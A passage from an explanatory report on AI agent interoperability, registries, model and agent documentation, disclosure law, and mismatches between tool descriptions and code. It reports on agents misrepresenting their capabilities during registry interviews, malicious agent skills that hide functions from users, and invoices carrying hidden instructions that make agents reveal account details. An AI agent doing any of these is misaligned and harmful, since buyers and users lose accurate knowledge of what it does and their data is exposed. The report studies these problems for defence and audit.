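The most common defect is a tool name that another server also uses. A server's author could hardly notice it, because a sensible name like `read_file` causes trouble only when a client connects to two servers that both use it. Descriptions that give the wrong meaning for a parameter are closer to the `days_outstanding` problem, because a model can follow the description and still send the wrong value. If a description omits the return value, the model has to guess what the result means. An answer of "3" from the mail tool could mean three emails sent or error number three.

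These counts are rough. Wang and colleagues variously call the items they counted "cases", "instances" and "tools", so their claim that 73% of servers have repeated tool names may mix units. They also give no error rate for gpt-4o-mini's judgements. The snapshot dates from four months after MCP's release, before most of the projects in the GitHub count existed, and descriptions may have improved since.

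Wang and colleagues tested whether the defects matter by altering the descriptions and leaving the code alone. For ten types of server, they wrote descriptions that were good or bad in one category at a time. They gave gpt-4o-mini 1,000 requests, ranging from "Read file" to a full file path with the reason for needing it. They replaced the tool names with random identifiers so that only the descriptions could influence the model's choice.

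| Heading | Chosen with a good description | Chosen with a poor one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 points |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 points |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 points |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 points |

A clear statement of the tool's purpose mattered most for short requests, where it made a difference of 14.2 points. Completeness mattered more as requests grew more detailed, with its effect rising from 3.6 points for the shortest requests to 8.3 for the most detailed.

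In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues assembled ten groups of five real servers, with every server in a group doing the same job, such as managing calendars or files. In each group, they fixed the defects in one server's description and left the other four descriptions unchanged. The model chose the server with the corrected description 72% of the time, ranging from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems.

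Wang and colleagues compare this with the 20% expected if the model chose at random. A better comparison would be how often the model chose the same server before the rewrite, since it may already have favoured some servers. Neither experiment tested the most common defect, repeated names, because the identifiers were random.

Both experiments measured which tool the model chose, not whether it then completed the task. In the second experiment all five servers did the same job, so the model's preference for one of them helped the user little but greatly benefited that server's author, whether or not the tool was any better than its rivals. This encourages honest authors to write clearly and dishonest ones to exaggerate.

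Two agents can also read the same text and act on it differently. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the same agent skills to nine combinations of language model and harness (the software that runs the agent). The skills raised the average success rate in all nine, but on 32 of the 87 tasks they helped some combinations and hurt others.

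One task was to schedule exams, and its skills favoured integer programming. DeepSeek's model, running in the Codex harness, succeeded in all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same skills in the same harness, once by switching to a simpler method when the recommended one failed. Cheng and colleagues ran each condition only three times per task, so chance probably explains some of the 32 reversals. Even so, a vendor can't assume that a skill that works with one model will work with another.

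### What agent registries lose in translation

An agent registry is a searchable catalogue of agents. If it covers several protocols, its designers have to decide which facts go into a common record and what happens to the rest.

*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a directory of OASF records, which use shared categories for skills, domains (such as `finance.retail`) and features (such as `streaming-output`). One index links each skill to the records that list it, and another links each record to the servers that hold a copy. Every search must include a skill, and the directory then narrows the results by any domains and features the client adds.

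The directory does little translation. It attaches MCP or A2A details to the common record as an extension, which software ignores if it doesn't recognise it. This preserves the vendor's original wording, but the directory doesn't index free-form tags, so a search would not use the `reminders` tag on the invoice agent's card. Muscariello and colleagues present an architecture with a reference implementation, design targets and cost formulas, but they don't measure how often a search finds a suitable agent.

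Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) plan a fuller translation in *AgentHub*. Their registry has a core manifest with required fields for an agent's capabilities, inputs and outputs, protocols, permissions and dependencies. Adapters would convert an MCP description or A2A card into this manifest and back. Pautsch and colleagues would then compare the result with the original to see which details survived.

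The invoice agent's descriptions suggest that such a test would find information in one format that has no dedicated field in the other. Its mail tool has an MCP input schema and four hints about its effects, but an A2A card has no field for either. An adapter producing a card would have to drop this information, turn it into free text, or put it in an extension.

The manifest's permissions field is harder to fill because neither A2A nor MCP has an equivalent field that an adapter could translate. Someone has to supply the missing information, and they may be tempted to guess because the field is required.

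A common manifest can also be vague. AgentHub's sample manifest for a code-review agent gives the MCP version as "v1", although MCP identifies its versions by date. One of the agent's constraints is "No direct writes to main branch", which is clear to a programmer but is free text that software would have to interpret.

When Pautsch and colleagues wrote the paper, they had only designed the adapters and round-trip tests. They had measured only search, using eight live agents and 24 requests. The agents came in four pairs with overlapping abilities, so more than one could plausibly handle each request. All eight used A2A, so the test involved no translation between protocols.

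Pautsch and colleagues tested a search that combined keywords with similarity of meaning. It put the right agent first for 83% of requests and took about half a second. When they added a stage that interviewed the leading candidates, that share fell to 74% and each search took 101 seconds. The test had only 24 requests, so the drop in accuracy amounts to about two answers and may be chance. They intended the interviews mainly to collect evidence about the agents. They also observed agents misrepresenting their capabilities during the test, which they report as a weakness.

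Guo and colleagues propose avoiding a fixed vocabulary. A language model would convert each agent's profile into a list of numbers, so that profiles with similar meanings end up close together. For example, they say "path planning" should match "route optimization", and the same method could presumably match "payment reminders" with "dunning". This would help an assistant find the invoice agent under either name, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent counts late days from a different date.

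### Does interoperability make systems safer?

One argument for common formats is that they make AI systems easier to inspect, and the MCP study supports this. Wang and colleagues could examine thousands of servers from unrelated authors because most of the servers register their tools in one of a few recognisable ways. A firm could run similar checks on every tool its agents use, which would be much harder if each connector had its own format.

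A firm can also replace a faulty agent more easily if competing agents use the same protocol. AgentHub's design would help, because the registry would record when a publisher withdraws a version and stop returning that version to clients. But a replacement that accepts the same messages may interpret them differently. For example, a new reminder agent might count late days in another way and email the wrong customers, even if the switch went smoothly.

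Having many agents to choose from also gives less protection if they all depend on the same component. Pautsch and colleagues note that the removal of one tiny JavaScript package, left-pad, disrupted thousands of software projects. They expect a similar risk if many agents rely on a single base agent.

The main danger is that easy connection lets software delegate work to unknown suppliers. When a firm had to build a custom connector for each new supplier, an engineer spent time on the work and had some chance of noticing a problem. With A2A, an assistant can fetch a supplier's card and send a task in seconds, even if nobody at the firm has heard of that supplier. Pautsch and colleagues also warn that agents which recommend or install one another could create feedback loops that spread poor or unsafe agents.

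A registry could let clients filter for safety, but a search may still return agents that don't match the filter. Muscariello and colleagues give the example of a search for agents whose records declare the feature `eval.safety.v1-pass`. If no agent matches all the criteria, they suggest that a client could drop one and show near misses, starting with the criterion that has the longest list of agents. That could be the safety criterion. A person looking at the results might notice, but an assistant choosing automatically might take the first agent on the list.

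A firm can get most of the benefits of a common format without accepting this risk. It can use A2A and MCP to connect agents that its staff have approved, and keep its assistant from searching for others. The small number of public agent cards suggests that few organisations relied on open searches in 2026.

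## How much do developers disclose, and what does the law require?

Disclosure varies widely by type of developer. People who upload models to Hugging Face often list training settings but leave out limitations. The largest AI companies publish long safety reports but reveal little about their training data. Companies that sell agents describe features and connections but rarely give safety results. New laws require developers to disclose some of the missing information, mostly to regulators or business customers. Of the main duties described below, only one requires a machine-readable format.

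### Model cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of model cards, is now mostly of historical interest because its data date from 1 October 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 74,970 models it counted on Hugging Face, only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Liang and colleagues used software to search each card for keywords. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact.

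| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even when a model card has a limitations section, that section can lack detail. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production use. A disclaimer like this may protect the developer, but it doesn't describe what goes wrong when someone uses the model. Across all cards with a limitations section, about 30% discussed limits of the data and 27% discussed limits of the model.

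Environmental impact was the rarest section, and in 542 of 639 cases automated training tools had tracked the emissions and added the section themselves. This takes developers little effort, but it works only for facts that a program can measure during training, so a training tool could not work out, for example, that the invoice agent shouldn't threaten to take customers to court.

### The trial with 42 models

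Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards lead to more downloads. They chose 42 fairly popular models whose cards were missing or had at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards averaging about 600 words, spending around 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. As a control, they left the cards of 92 similar models unchanged.

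In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the controls, so there was no sign of an effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving, and the holiday should have affected the control models too. The successful batch had only 16 models, so the evidence that cards attract users is weak. The trial also measured only downloads, so it can't show whether anyone used a model more carefully after reading its card.

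Someone outside the development team could write a decent card in 40 minutes by gathering existing information, but couldn't have run new safety tests in that time. Some blanks can therefore be filled quickly, while others require work that nobody has done.

### Five hundred sentiment models, read by hand

Model cards look worse when people read them than when researchers search them for keywords. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examined the 500 most downloaded Hugging Face models for a common form of sentiment analysis, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators checked each card for 39 items from Hugging Face's template and rated each item as fully, partly or not covered. The majority vote determined the final rating.

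The annotators found nothing on bias, risks and limitations in 96% of the cards, and nothing on out-of-scope uses in 99%. They also found that 68% had nothing on the training data and 59% had nothing on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. A keyword search could easily count a card as having a training section because it lists a few hyperparameters, even if it never identifies the training data.

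Some omissions made the models hard to use. For 23% of the models, the annotators couldn't tell what the output labels meant. If a model returned "LABEL_0" for a customer's email, the user might have no way to know whether the email was angry or pleased.

Most of these 500 "popular" models had hardly any users, since the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads among the 1,207 models that Kadasi and colleagues identified. Models with fuller cards tended to have more downloads (a rank correlation of 0.62), so an average weighted by downloads would probably look better. Kadasi and colleagues point out that causation could run either way, since developers may spend more time on a card once a model has users.

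### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) report much higher rates in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They coded 100 Hugging Face cards as "detailed", "mentioned only" or "absent" in 11 categories. More than 90% of the cards at least mentioned architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and about 60% addressed bias, though often superficially. About 20% addressed interpretability, meaning how well people can understand the model's workings.

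This is not good evidence of rapid progress since 2022. Mamirov and colleagues chose 100 cards from a range of model types and sizes, but they don't explain how they selected them. A sample with a larger share of well-known models would produce higher rates even if the typical card hadn't changed.

Mamirov and colleagues found that the 100 cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, 52 for evaluation and 38 for training. Even licence information appeared under eight names. A program looking for "Intended Use" would wrongly record that information as missing if it appeared under another heading. The researchers recommend that developers also publish the core facts as JSON in a shared schema.

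They then scored 50 models automatically. Their software searched the web for each item on a checklist, and three language models voted on whether the documentation was detailed, superficial or absent. This cost less than $3 in total. Safety evaluation and critical risks together account for 45% of the checklist's points. Models lost the most points on deception, a combined 148 of the 200 available (4 per model).

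The low cost makes repeated checks possible, but there are reasons to be cautious about the scores. Mamirov and colleagues don't report how often the language models agreed with human scorers. They also say their framework has 23 subsections, but their table lists 36.

### Thirty agents

Agent documentation matters more to the finance manager than model cards do, because it should cover the tools and permissions that model cards leave out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents. The researchers used public information up to the end of 2025 and didn't test the agents themselves. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four companies made substantive comments.

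Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). The blanks were concentrated in eight fields per agent on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 fields (56%) were blank. If both totals count blanks in the same way, 8% of the other fields were blank.

Agents for company workflows, the group closest to the invoice agent, had the highest share of blank safety fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Their makers often document compliance with data-security standards instead, which is useful to the firm but doesn't show whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in an invoice. Many of these makers also build on another company's model, and only four of the 30 agents had a system card about the agent itself.

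Disclosure varied widely between products. Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety fields for Anthropic's Claude Code, but on only one for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus.

### Thirteen large developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader and covers companies as well as their models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time.

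The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The results by topic almost reverse the pattern on Hugging Face:

| Topic | Indicators | Average score | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and other inputs | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model, its tests and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Use, policies and monitoring | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

These companies tended to publish both capability and risk evaluations, but outsiders often couldn't reproduce them. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

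The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the fall in October 2026. But the two averages aren't comparable. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers also made several indicators stricter. The sample of companies changed too, and only half as many submitted reports as in 2024.

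Companies that stopped disclosing specific information are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still had one of the three highest scores.

### Are safety fields emptier than capability fields?

Developers usually disclose less about safety than about other subjects, but the gap is smaller when safety test results are compared with other test results. The gap in the Agent Index is large (56% of safety fields are blank, against 8% of the rest) partly because the other fields include easy entries such as a product's price and release date. The table below compares the closest equivalents in each study.

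| Study | Capability information present | Safety information present |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, all cards | Evaluation: 15% | Limitations: 17% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | Evaluation details: about 26% | Bias, risks and limitations: 4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Evaluation metrics: over 90% | Safety evaluation: about 65% |
| Staufer and colleagues | Capability benchmarks: 9 of 30 agents | Internal safety results: 5 of 30 agents |

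In the 2022 cards, capability results were about as rare as limitations. Later studies found a clearer gap between the two. Neither kind of result is common among agents, and 21 of the 30 products have no published capability benchmark. Developers disclose more about connections, with 20 of the 30 agents documented as supporting MCP. Companies have an obvious reason to publish this, because customers need the information to connect their tools.

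### What a completeness score cannot show

A completeness score doesn't measure accuracy, so the invoice agent's header would have scored the same before and after the June change made it false. The score also depends on what the checklist covers. In two studies published in December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the companies with about 80% of the available points, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100. The studies covered different versions of xAI's Grok model, but the checklists probably explain much of the difference. Published safety evaluations count heavily in the Atlas, while the Index has 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs. A buyer worried about manipulation and an author worried about copyright could reasonably prefer different scores.

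Some information counted as missing is public, but the researchers didn't find it. For the six companies that hadn't submitted reports, Wan and colleagues searched by hand and with an AI agent. The agent found additional information on 8 to 17 indicators per company, and the human team found information the agent had missed on 4 to 16. After all 13 companies had a chance to respond to their draft scores, the average rose by almost 10 points. The Index therefore partly measures how easily an outsider can find information and how much effort a company puts into helping.

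### What a blank field can mean

Suppose the invoice agent's documentation has a field for tests with hidden instructions, and the field is empty. The vendor may never have run such a test. It may have run one and kept the result secret, or believe that the question doesn't apply. The company that made the base model may have results that the vendor has never seen. Or someone may have forgotten to fill in the field. The finance manager should respond differently in each case but can't tell from the file which one applies.

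Researchers have had to make some of these distinctions themselves, though the original format could have recorded them. Staufer and colleagues use "None found" when they can't find public information, "None" for a confirmed absence, and "Not applicable" when a field is irrelevant to the agent. The Transparency Index generally awards a point if a company says that it lacks a piece of information and names the supplier that has it. A company can also earn the point by explaining that a contract prohibits disclosure.

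A format could do this by giving every important field a status as well as a value:

| Status | Meaning | What the vendor must add |
|---|---|---|
| `reported` | The answer is in the file | Date and method |
| `none` | The vendor checked and there is nothing to report | What it checked |
| `not_tested` | Nobody has run the test, as far as the vendor knows | Any planned date |
| `withheld` | An answer exists but isn't public | Reason, and who may see it |
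| `held_elsewhere` | Another company has the answer | That company's name |
| `not_applicable` | The question doesn't arise | Why not |

The entry for the hidden-instruction test might then look like this:

```yaml
hidden_instruction_test:
  status: withheld
  reason: security
  held_by: Invoice Vendor Ltd
  available_to: buyers under a confidentiality agreement
  reviewed: 2026-09-01
```

The firm's purchasing software could reject a product marked `not_tested`, or automatically request this product's confidential results. It should treat a field without a status as unanswered, not as "no problems found". The status should also expire when the vendor changes the model or its tools, because a test of version 2.2 may not apply to version 2.3.

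A vendor that had never run the test might still choose `withheld` because it sounds better than `not_tested`. Requiring the vendor to say who may see the results makes this lie riskier, because a buyer can ask for them. A vendor could also misuse `not_applicable`, for example by writing that hidden instructions don't matter because "the agent only reads invoices". The stated reason would at least let a knowledgeable reader spot the mistake.

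### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate documentation duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and for high-risk systems. The language model inside the invoice agent would probably count as a general-purpose model.

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists what a model's provider must document for regulators, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training methods, origin of the data, computing power and energy use. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must add their evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, but the public can't.

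Annex XII covers information for companies that build the model into their own products, such as the invoice vendor. The provider must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The minimum list includes acceptable uses, input formats and data sources, but not safety test results. The vendor could receive everything on the list and still not know how often the model follows hidden instructions.

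It might not receive even that much. The Act exempts free and open-source models from both annexes if their parameters, architecture and usage information are public and they don't pose systemic risk. The invoice vendor's base model could well qualify, though its maker would still have to publish a summary of the training content.

The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the two annexes and marks which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Its fixed headings would make it fairly easy to turn into a schema, but people fill it in as a document and the Code doesn't require a machine-readable version. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on transparency than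 other companies. This doesn't show that the Code made them more transparent, because more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

These model duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has not had this power long enough to build much of an enforcement record.

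Article 71 of the EU AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems and calls for its information to be machine-readable. Entries include the provider, the intended purpose, a brief account of the data and operating logic, and whether the system is still on sale. Systems used in policing, migration and border control go in a restricted section. The required entries don't include test results, so a program could find every registered recruitment tool but couldn't rank them by error rate.

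The database will take longer to become useful than originally planned. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The invoice agent probably won't appear in the database at all, because sending payment reminders isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If its vendor added a feature that assesses consumers' creditworthiness, which is on the list, the vendor might have to register.

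### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new or substantially changed model, they must publish a transparency report stating the model's intended uses, restrictions, languages and output types. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can put all of this in a system card or model card, and the law doesn't require a machine-readable format.

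SB 53 also lets a developer redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Where those concerns permit, the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. The required description is close to the `withheld` status proposed above, although it's written for a human reader.

California law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

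New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). It follows California's approach, requiring the largest developers to publish safety documents and report incidents to the state. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Machine-readable? | Enforcement |
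|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Not required | Commission fines since August 2026 |
| Annex XII | Companies building on the model | Not required | Same as Annex XI |
| Model Documentation Form | Regulators and downstream companies, item by item | Not required | Voluntary, but supports duties under the Act |
| Article 71 database | Mostly the public | Yes | Mainly national authorities, once the high-risk duties apply |
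| SB 53 | The public; some risk summaries go only to the state | Not required | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The public and the state | Not required | State penalties from 2027 |

None of these duties would require anyone to give the finance manager a safety test result for the invoice agent. They cover very large models, companies that build on general-purpose models, and a list of high-risk uses, none of which includes her purchase. She would have to ask for the result herself, preferably before signing the contract.

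### Why developers withhold information

Developers have long argued that competitors could copy what they disclose. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's creators, cited OpenAI as an example of how the industry was becoming less transparent.

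The trade-secret argument is reasonable for training methods and carefully chosen data, which can be expensive to develop and easy to imitate. Developers may also keep their data secret because of legal risk. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion in 2025, and a detailed list of sources could help other authors bring claims. Those authors therefore have an interest in seeing the list, and a developer's interest in hiding a possible legal violation shouldn't count for much against it.

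Security is a better reason for withholding some test details. If the invoice vendor published the exact hidden text that made its agent reveal account details, criminals could immediately copy it into an invoice. The same applies to details of how a company protects its model from theft.

Neither argument explains most of the blanks on Hugging Face, which seem more likely to come from a lack of time or interest. Someone who gives away a sentiment model, for example, has already released its most valuable part, and a warning that it misreads sarcasm would hardly help a competitor. Mamirov and colleagues also point to the cost of good documentation and the difficulty of collecting facts from engineers, safety staff and communications teams who work separately.

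Of the companies that didn't take part in the 2025 Transparency Index, one said its team was too busy, another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and a third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies serving business customers. Yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers. IBM met 95 indicators, including six that no other company met. Its example undermines the claim that serving business customers makes disclosure impractical, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI, which competes in different ways, could disclose as much without disadvantage.

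The case for disclosure is strongest for facts that help users but are of little use to rivals or attackers. Intended uses, known failures, and the date and type of safety tests mostly fit this description. For more sensitive facts, a developer can give some readers more detail than others, as both the EU's annexes and SB 53 allow. The invoice vendor could publish how many hidden-instruction attacks it tried, how many succeeded and which version it tested, but show the successful attacks only to regulators and to buyers who agree to keep them confidential.

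## How often do descriptions match what systems do?

Researchers who compare descriptions with software find frequent mismatches. In a 2026 study of MCP servers, about one tool in nine had a description that didn't match its code. Two older kinds of machine-readable self-declaration, website privacy policies and app privacy labels, seem to have been less accurate. Many of the errors seem to come from neglect, guesswork or attempts to get past a filter, though some authors hide harmful functions on purpose. These findings come from software that outsiders could inspect, so they don't give an error rate for a closed service such as the invoice agent.

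### What counts as an inconsistency

A language model choosing an MCP tool can read the tool's description but not its code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, treat each tool as a pair, T = (D, C). D is everything the model can see, including the tool's name and input schema, and C is the code. Φ stands for what the tool does, and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. Both have a claimed version, taken from the description, and an actual version, taken from the code. A tool has a description-code inconsistency (DCI) under this condition:

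DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

A tool fails if its function differs from the claimed one or if it has an effect that its author didn't disclose. The function has to match exactly, but the effects only have to be on the disclosed list. If an author warns that a tool may write to the disk and it never does, the tool still passes. That suits a safety check, since a needless warning usually does less harm than a missing one. But an author could also pass by listing every conceivable effect, and a buyer would learn almost nothing from that description.

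Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into four subtypes of mismatched function and three of undeclared side effects. The table illustrates them with an invented tool that searches a firm's invoices.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Find invoices in the accounts by customer name" | Also searches the firm's cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Find invoices in the accounts and cloud storage" | Searches only the accounts |
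| Misclaimed functionality | "Find invoices in the accounts by customer name" | Looks up an exchange rate |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process invoices" | Searches by customer name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Find invoices in the accounts by customer name" | Indexes the whole disk before each search |
| State mutation | "Find invoices in the accounts by customer name" | Also marks each invoice as read |
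| Data leakage | "Find invoices in the accounts by customer name" | Also sends the search term to an outside analytics service |

Ambiguity does not fit the formula well, because a description like "process invoices" is too vague to check against the code. Such a description is closer to being incomplete than inaccurate.

Some real cases are more worrying than these. One author wrote that a trading tool would ask for the user's approval before submitting an order, but the code submitted orders immediately. Another described a PDF converter as local, although it uploaded each file to an outside service. If the invoice vendor had used that converter, its agent would have sent customers' bills to a company the buyer had never heard of, and the vendor could have unknowingly repeated the error in its own documentation.

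### Asking the question in both directions

Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, which compares tools' descriptions with their code without running the tools. It uses ordinary program analysis to find each tool in the source code and extract its description. The analysis then follows calls from the tool's main function through up to three levels of helper functions, and notes sensitive operations such as web requests. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the collected code with the description.

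The wording of the question strongly affected the model's answers, so DCIChecker asks in one prompt whether the description and code are consistent and in another whether they are inconsistent. If both answers give the same label, including the same subtype, the checker accepts it. If they differ, a third prompt gives the model the reasons for both answers and asks for a final decision.

Two of the researchers labelled 400 real tools by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the checker flagged.

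| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it consistent?" only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| "Is it inconsistent?" only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

With the same evidence, the model missed more than half of the inconsistencies when it was asked about consistency. A firm that asks a language model whether a description matches the code could get a falsely reassuring answer. The two prompts led to different labels for 153 of the 400 tools, so more than a third of the cases were decided by arbitration.

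DCIChecker's recall in normal use is probably lower than the reported 97.5%. Shi and colleagues tested it on 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed, although it passes far more tools than it flags. They found five missed inconsistencies among the 200 passes, or 2.5%. If the same share holds for all of the roughly 15,100 tools that passed, the checker missed about 380 and its recall was nearer 83%. Because this estimate rests on only five misses, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%.

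The selection also favors DCIChecker in comparisons, since nearly all of the 197 real inconsistencies were in the sample because DCIChecker had flagged them. It found 192 of them, while Shi and colleagues' reconstruction of an earlier method, MCPDiff, found 90 and the security scanner Agent Scan found 50. DCIChecker also did better on 280 invented inconsistencies, finding 263 to MCPDiff's 112, but it caught only 26 of the 40 ambiguous descriptions.

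### One tool in nine

For the main measurement, Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description, possibly because some developers didn't realise that the development kit takes descriptions from comments in the code. That left 17,030 tools to audit.

DCIChecker found 1,907 tools whose descriptions didn't match their code, or 9.93% of all extracted tools and 11.20% of those audited. The second figure measures accuracy better, because a missing description can't contradict the code. Allowing for the checker's false positives and missed cases, the real share may be closer to 13%. 775 servers (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool.

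Servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8.27% of the total but accounted for 60.30% of the cases. These servers often repeated the same kind of mistake, perhaps because their developers used one template or followed the same habits for every tool. A buyer who finds one false description on a server therefore has good reason to check the others.

Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.40% of the 1,907 cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that many authors describe features they intend to add. Overclaiming wastes time and can lead to a tool being chosen when it shouldn't be, but users may notice that a promised feature is missing.

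Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the cases, or about 470 tools. This is only 2.8% of the audited tools, but these side effects are harder to notice because the task itself succeeds. The finance manager would receive her converted invoice and have no reason to ask where else the file had gone. The count may be too low because DCIChecker assigned each tool to one main subtype, and some tools had both kinds of problem.

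These figures count every mismatch equally, whether it is an undisclosed temporary file or a leaked password. Shi and colleagues illustrate the consequences with eight tools they inspected by hand, but they didn't measure how often a mismatch damaged data or caused an agent to fail.

### Why the rate doesn't apply to closed services

The invoice vendor runs its agent on its own computers and its customers can't read the code, so DCIChecker would have nothing to analyse. Even if the vendor published its source code, outsiders would need a way to confirm that the server was running it. The vendor could also change a setting, such as how long it keeps uploaded invoices, without changing the code.

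Testing from outside would catch some errors. The finance manager could submit a disputed invoice and see whether the agent sent a reminder anyway. But she couldn't see whether the vendor had kept a copy of the invoice or passed it to another company. Outside tests are therefore weakest at detecting undeclared side effects, where wrong descriptions are already hardest to notice.

Descriptions of closed services could be more accurate than those of public MCP servers, since the vendors often have paying customers and contracts, or less accurate, since outsiders can't detect inaccurate descriptions. The study also leaves out most open servers, because it covers only those written in Python, which make up nearly 40% of working MCP servers.

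### Hidden functions in agent skills

DCIChecker doesn't assess whether an author meant to mislead anyone, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for malicious authors in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They collected 98,380 agent skills from two community registries in January 2026, and automated pattern matching flagged 4,287 as suspicious. They then ran those skills in isolated environments with fake passwords and keys as bait, and two people reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously.

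They confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the collection. Of these, 115 (73.2%) had at least one function that neither reviewer could have inferred from the public documentation. The operators of both registries removed every reported skill.

The 73.2% partly reflects one attacker's habits, because a single actor produced 54.1% of the malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues also looked for undocumented functions only in skills they had already confirmed as malicious, so the figure excludes harmless skills with incomplete descriptions and isn't a rate of concealment across all skills.

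The 157 confirmed cases are a minimum. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks their tests had missed, which would imply roughly 80 more across all 4,130. Another 93.2% contained triggers that the 60-second test never set off, so the test couldn't show what those skills would have done. Time-limited tests can miss a hidden function if its author delays it.

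Reading the main instruction file more carefully would have helped in many cases. Across the 157 skills, 84.2% of the individual security problems were in that file, not in scripts or settings. Users who never open it can miss harmful content even when that content isn't hidden.

### P3P: the privacy codes that browsers believed

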